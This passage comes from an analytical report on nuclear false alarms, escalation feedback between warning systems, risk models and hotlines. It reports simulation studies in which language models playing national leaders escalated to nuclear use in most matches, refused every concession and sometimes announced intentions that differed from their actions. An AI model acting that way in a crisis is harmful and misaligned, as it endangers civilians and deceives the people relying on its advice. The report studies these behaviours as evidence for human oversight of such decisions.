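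Judging by Marsh's timeline, faster software might save two or three minutes. Evaluating the satellite data and making the final assessment take about half a minute each, and the conferences take perhaps a minute each. Software can't shorten the three to seven minutes before radar confirms a launch, because that delay depends on the missile's path. The saving would be small in a land-based attack, where a president already has 17 to 21 minutes, but in a submarine attack it could double the time available or provide some where there had been none.

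The larger benefit would come from explaining false alarms sooner, as software might have done in June 1980. But speeding up only the easy cases would lower the average time needed to explain an alarm without reducing the danger. In the example with stubborn alarms, halving the time for the easy 95 percent cuts the overall average from 2 minutes to 1.5, but about once every 16 years an alarm still takes longer to explain than the ten-minute limit allows.

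Software could also end the checking too early. In the Wallace model, an alarm is resolved when staff correctly recognize it as false. A program that quickly labeled a false alarm as real with high confidence would shorten the checking without resolving the alarm.

Governments may also use up the time they gain from faster processing. A government that trusted its software might stop waiting for a second sensor to confirm the warning, or leave the president out of the early conferences because it expected the final briefing to be quicker. An adversary worried that faster warning would let its target's missiles escape an attack might deploy weapons with shorter flight times. None of this is inevitable, but faster processing gives leaders more time to think only if governments protect that time.

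No government has published how long its alarms take to resolve, with or without AI, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. A warning center could find out by recording the time from each alarm to its explanation. It should look mainly at the slowest few percent, because those alarms might still be unresolved when a president has to decide.

### Ways to gain time without software

Governments can also give each other more time to decide. Barrett and colleagues modeled an agreement to keep missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the model, the median annual chance of a launch on a false alarm fell from 0.9 to 0.5 percent if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 percent if both did. The other country would have to believe that the submarines had moved, which is difficult to verify because submarines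 are designed to be hard to find.

De-alerting means changing weapons so that nobody can launch them within minutes, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argues that keeping hundreds of US and Russian weapons ready to launch increases the chance of a mistaken launch, and that growing tension makes this risk more urgent. If weapons take hours to prepare, staff can wait past the predicted time of impact and see whether the alarm was false.

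The best-known objection to taking weapons off alert is that putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparing to attack, and each side might race to finish first. It is also hard to verify that the other side's weapons are really off alert. To avoid both problems, Podvig has suggested that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never be sure of catching them unready. Barrett and colleagues calculated that doing this half the time would cut the risk by about half if both countries took part and by about a quarter if only one did. But a government might well keep its forces on alert throughout a crisis, when the risk is highest.

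The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* rejects the criticism behind calls for de-alerting. It points out that the president has options besides using the missiles or losing them, and that sensors help maximize decision time. It also argues that a real attack would probably come during rising tension or a conventional war, which makes a false alarm improbable. The first point is correct and is a reason to doubt models in which an unresolved alarm leads straight to a launch. The last argument is weaker, because false alarms may also be more common in a crisis.

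A government could instead leave its missiles as they are and give up the option of launching them under attack. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the option adds little to deterrence, because the United States would retaliate after a real attack anyway, and that it makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false. Another War on the Rocks article calls for a "decide-under-attack" posture that would replace a rushed decision with a more deliberate one, partly because of the limits of machine learning and the biases of people who use it.

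If a state gives up launch under attack, its retaliation might be weaker or might not come at all. Missiles destroyed in their silos can't retaliate, and an attacker who expected to destroy them might find a first strike more tempting. An attack might also kill the president, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult. Submarines reduce the first problem because they can survive to retaliate, but they still need an order. A state that wants to give up launch under attack therefore has to be able to keep its leaders and communications working through a first strike, and to convince its adversary that it can.

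US officials have known the arguments against prompt launch for decades. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) include White House adviser William Odom's critique of launch under attack. Successive administrations have kept the option anyway. Their reasons may be sound for a country that doubts its command system would survive an attack, but then protecting that system would give leaders more time to decide than faster warning could.

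## How responses to a false alarm can lead to escalation

The danger of a false alarm comes from how a government responds to it. The other side's warning system may detect that response, and the other side's reaction may then seem to confirm the original alarm.

### From alarm to war

For a false alarm to lead to escalation, several things have to go wrong in turn. Officers, who usually explain an alarm within a few minutes, must fail to do so, and leaders must believe the alarm is real. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that overconfident people tend to neglect base rates, and that rulers who surround themselves with loyalists rarely hear that they might be wrong. The leaders must then ready their forces visibly and for long enough that the other side notices. The other side must take this for the start of an attack and ready its own forces.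 Finally, the first side must mistake this response to its own move for confirmation of the alarm.

If each of these five steps had a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, only one false alarm in 100,000 would lead to all five. But a crisis makes every step more likely at once. If each step had a 1 in 2 chance, one false alarm in 32 would lead to all five, though someone would still have to decide to fire.

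### Two reliable systems that mislead each other

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are in a crisis and neither plans to attack. Each puts the chance that the other will attack that day at 1 in 1,000. A has the warning system from the earlier examples, with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Each side also watches for signs that the other is readying its forces. It expects to see such signs before 90 percent of attacks and on 1 percent of other days, so they have a likelihood ratio of 90.

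| What happens | A's estimate that B is attacking | B's estimate that A is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| The day begins | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A's system gives a false alarm | 50% | 0.1% |
| A readies its forces | 50% | 8% |
| B readies its forces in reply | 98.9% | 8% |
| A moves to its highest alert | 98.9% | 89% |

A is now just short of the 99 percent threshold for launching used earlier, and one more move by B would take it past.

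The mistake is in using the ratio of 90, which comes from days when neither side was reacting to the other. No sensor failed after the first alarm. Once A has readied its forces, B will probably ready its own whether or not it plans to attack. If B would do so 90 percent of the time when it doesn't plan to attack and 99 percent of the time when it does, the ratio is only 1.1, and A's estimate should rise from 50 to 52 percent. To make this correction, software needs a record of what its own side has just done as well as data about the adversary.

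On an ordinary day, the same alarm would probably not lead to escalation. A would put the chance of attack at 1 percent and ready its forces. B's estimate would rise from 0.001 percent to about 0.09 percent, slightly below the 0.1 percent at which readying its own forces makes sense, so B would do nothing.

How far the loop runs depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each raises its alert by g steps for every step the other takes, A's first step leads to g steps by B, then g² more by A, and so on. For g below 1, A ends up at

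1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1/(1 − g²)

steps. That is 1.3 steps if g is 0.5 and 5.3 steps if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the alerts keep rising until somebody chooses to stop.

Better detection could increase g, because a side can react only to what it notices. Government Executive (2018) reports a related warning from the research organization RAND that even a modest improvement in combining data on the location of the other side's missiles might make that side feel much less secure. A state that fears for its mobile missiles has a reason to move them early in a crisis, which will look like preparation for war.

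### Precautions that the other side can see

The 0.1 percent threshold for raising readiness is based on the assumption that being caught unready is 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert. This leaves out the chance that a needless alert causes a war. Suppose this chance is 1 in 100 in a crisis, and that the war would be ten times as bad as being caught unready. A needless alert is then, on average, about 100 times as bad as the disruption alone, and the threshold rises to about 9 percent. In the example, B's estimate of 8 percent would no longer justify readying its forces, so the loop would stop there.

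Some precautions are invisible from abroad, such as waking more officers or switching to a backup computer. Others seem purely defensive to the country taking them but not to foreign observers. Moving commanders to an alternate headquarters protects them, but it was also among the signs of war that Soviet intelligence looked for. Bombers in the air can turn back, but until they do, foreign observers can't be sure that the flight is only a precaution.

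Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD once in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive reports from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw a danger that high tension could produce one positive report and a faulty sensor the other. If the tension came partly from the other side's reaction to an American alert, the two reports would not have been independent.

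### Accurate reports without context

The intelligence in the Chinese ship case was wrong, but accurate reports can also feed the loop. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that accurate information can mislead when it arrives without context. They imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for war.

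Improved sensors could cause this mistake even if the adversary changes nothing. Suppose launchers leave their bases 50 times a year for training, and the old system detected five of those trips. A new system that detects all 50 would show ten times as much activity. An official who compared this year's count with last year's would wrongly conclude that a build-up was under way.

Slovic and Lin also describe a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. When offered a nuclear strike that would end the war but kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on, compared with 27.6 percent in a separate group told the strike would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either strike rose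 to 40 percent.

Participants saw the same kind of plain, explicit casualty figures throughout, so accurate information did not stop the choice of options from swaying them. The experiment asked about starting a nuclear war rather than reacting to a warning, and its participants were not officials, so it is better evidence on how software should present options than on how leaders would treat an alarm.

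### Why past alarms ended without the loop

Soviet observers might have noticed the precautions US forces took during the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but no Soviet alert is known to have followed. The alarms lasted from about six minutes to half an hour, so US forces were standing down before anyone in Moscow had much time to react.

According to Barrett and colleagues, US and Soviet forces were on heightened alert for almost exactly the same 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis, and neither side launched. Able Archer, the best-known suspected case of one side misreading the other's preparations, also ended without an attack.

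This record is good evidence that a false alarm is not likely to run out of control, but it is weaker evidence about a long alarm during a crisis. The United States held six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983. If none of them set off the loop, the chance that an alarm leading to such a conference does so could still be as high as 39 percent, by the statistical convention used earlier for the base rate. None of the six took place during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. Faster detection would also remove some of the protection that came from alarms being short, because the other side would see a precaution before it was over.

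### Barrett's model of mistaken war

According to RAND, the United States does not seem to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The model by Barrett and colleagues is one of the most explicit public attempts to calculate this risk. It uses a fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the model, a false alarm causes a launch only if it seems serious enough to involve the U.S. president or the Russian leader, and that leader then decides to fire. This can happen in calm times or in a crisis. The alarm can come from the kinds of fault already on record or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike.

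The model assumes that false alarms arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is then

Σ (yearly rate of each kind of false alarm × chance of every further condition it needs)

A computer repeated this calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs from ranges like these.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One crisis in 50 years, or up to three |
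| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile display conferences a year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches on a convincing false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 rocket |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

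The last two rows are close to guesses. Boris Yeltsin did not fire in 1995, and a formula like Laplace's gives an average chance of firing of one in three from that single case. The conference counts are real data, but they were 30 years old when the model appeared, and the model applies them to Russia as well.

The risk estimates given earlier, a median of 0.9 percent a year and a mean of 2 percent, assume that leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times. If leaders would believe one only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent. The 90 percent interval then runs from 0.001 to 5 percent, a factor of 5,000.

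Crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, although with these inputs they take up only about 14 hours in an average year. An hour of crisis is thus roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The means also imply that about one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. This seems high, and it depends heavily on the assumption that a leader who faced a convincing alarm in a crisis would launch half the time.

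Cutting the rate of false alarms reduces the calculated risk by a smaller proportion, but this is an artifact of the method. The model estimates the probability that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference from the number that have not done so, and fewer conferences provide less evidence that this step is rare.

The historical record provides only a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch rule out average risks only above about 8 percent a year. They also cite the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes, but his estimate and the model's are both uncertain, so their agreement is weak support for the model. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* finds that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

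The model also leaves out feedback between the two warning systems. It assumes that crises have outside causes, so a false alarm can't cause one, and that false alarms are independent, so an American alert can't change what the Russian system reports. This biases the risk estimate downward, while some of the broad input ranges probably bias it upward. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions, and nobody knows which are larger.

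### AI models as leaders in a crisis

Simulations can include the interaction that the fault tree leaves out. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

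At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the matches. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

Twelve of the matches had a deadline, and their results were very different from those of the nine without one. The table excludes matches in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Matches won without a deadline | Matches won with a deadline |
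|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when given a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its highest move was typically 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 with one. It would have looked like a cautious adviser if it had been tested only without a deadline.

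The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the matches. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

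These results partly reflect the game's rules. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so a side that conceded usually lost territory. A side that was behind on the last turn before a deadline had nothing to gain by waiting. Payne also concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The players always saw correctly what the other side had done, so the matches are evidence about how models react to an opponent's real moves, including accidental ones, but not about how they would react to a false alarm.

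### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test, published in August 2026, produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers used real countries as the decision-makers, shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

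In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's matches but recommended nuclear use in no more than 1.9 percent of its benchmark answers. Only part of this gap is due to a match containing many decisions. At a rate of 1.9 percent per decision, about 26 percent of 16-turn matches would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules of the game, the deadlines and the opponent's moves.

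The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. An official who asks a model once in an emergency won't know whether a second try, or a calmer description of the same facts, would have produced different advice.

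### What simulations can show about governments

Payne hopes that simulations like his can help scholars explore crises, if someone first checks the models against human reasoning. In one such check, a wargame about a US-China conflict, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The 95 percent rate of nuclear use is therefore not an estimate of what governments would do.

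AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* responds to studies like Payne's by arguing that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. It predicts that AI will instead raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

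The simulations are more informative about AI as an adviser. Staff may well use a language model to summarize a crisis or list options, and crises have deadlines. Newer models have already replaced the ones in both studies, so each new model needs its own test. A ministry could give the model the same crisis with and without a deadline and count how often its advice changes. The test could also include a false alarm, which neither study did.

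### Threats backed by automation

A government might hand the launch decision to an automated system to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to test whether that would work. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit nuclear threat that an automated launch system would carry out.

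Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. There was some evidence that automation strengthened these effects, but it was not consistent across the three samples. Automated threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because they made members of the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. The public also thought automation made accidental use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

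These are reactions to a story, so they can't show what a real government would do under threat. They do suggest a motive for removing people from the decision, even though a person who doubts the evidence may be the only thing that stops the escalation. In the example above, A's estimate reached 98.9 percent although B had planned nothing. An automatic system with a threshold slightly below that would have fired.

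Much of the risk from an automated retaliation system depends on what triggers it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were dead. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A false satellite report alone could not have triggered Perimeter, but it could trigger a system that acted on missile warning.

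### Notification, hotlines and shared data

Governments have tried to interrupt the loop by talking to each other. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine, and to specify the launch and impact areas. Such notice can keep a real launch from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't help with false alarms that occur without a launch. Only one of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980, the one about the Soviet submarine exercise, concerned missiles that had actually been fired.

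A launch notice must also reach the people watching the screens, which did not happen in Russia in 1995. Software could check every detection against a list of announced launches within seconds. Its designers would have to ensure that a notice about one missile did not cause the system to classify a second as harmless.

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and a 1971 agreement obliges each side to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A message that an alert is only a response to a faulty sensor is easy to send, and an attacker would send it too, so by itself it is weak evidence. Standing down visibly is more convincing. If A's forces stood down within an hour after 95 percent of false alarms, but in only 5 percent of cases where A planned to attack, seeing them do so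 would lower B's estimate in the example from 8 percent to about 0.5 percent.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US secretary of defense.

Sharing warning data has made the least progress. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case computer date errors caused false alarms. Later in 2000, the two governments agreed to set up a permanent joint center in Moscow, but it never opened. Data from a suspected attacker would be hard to trust during an alarm, so a joint center would be more useful for identifying launches by third countries and for helping each side learn, in calm periods, how its precautions look to the other. NTI, the nonprofit that called for fail-safe reviews, also suggests that nuclear powers share some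 of what they learn about cyber threats to warning systems.

The agreements that remain are under strain. An interviewee told Salon (2026) that the United States and Russia had just ended all the treaties that constrained their arsenals. The 1971 and 1988 agreements are separate from those treaties. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, but said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. That assurance is now more than three years old. China gave the United States some notice before it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but no standing agreement between the two countries required it to do so at the time.

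New START also required regular notices about the movement and status of missiles and bombers. These notices gave each side a record of what the other's forces normally did, context that the official in Slovic and Lin's example lacked.
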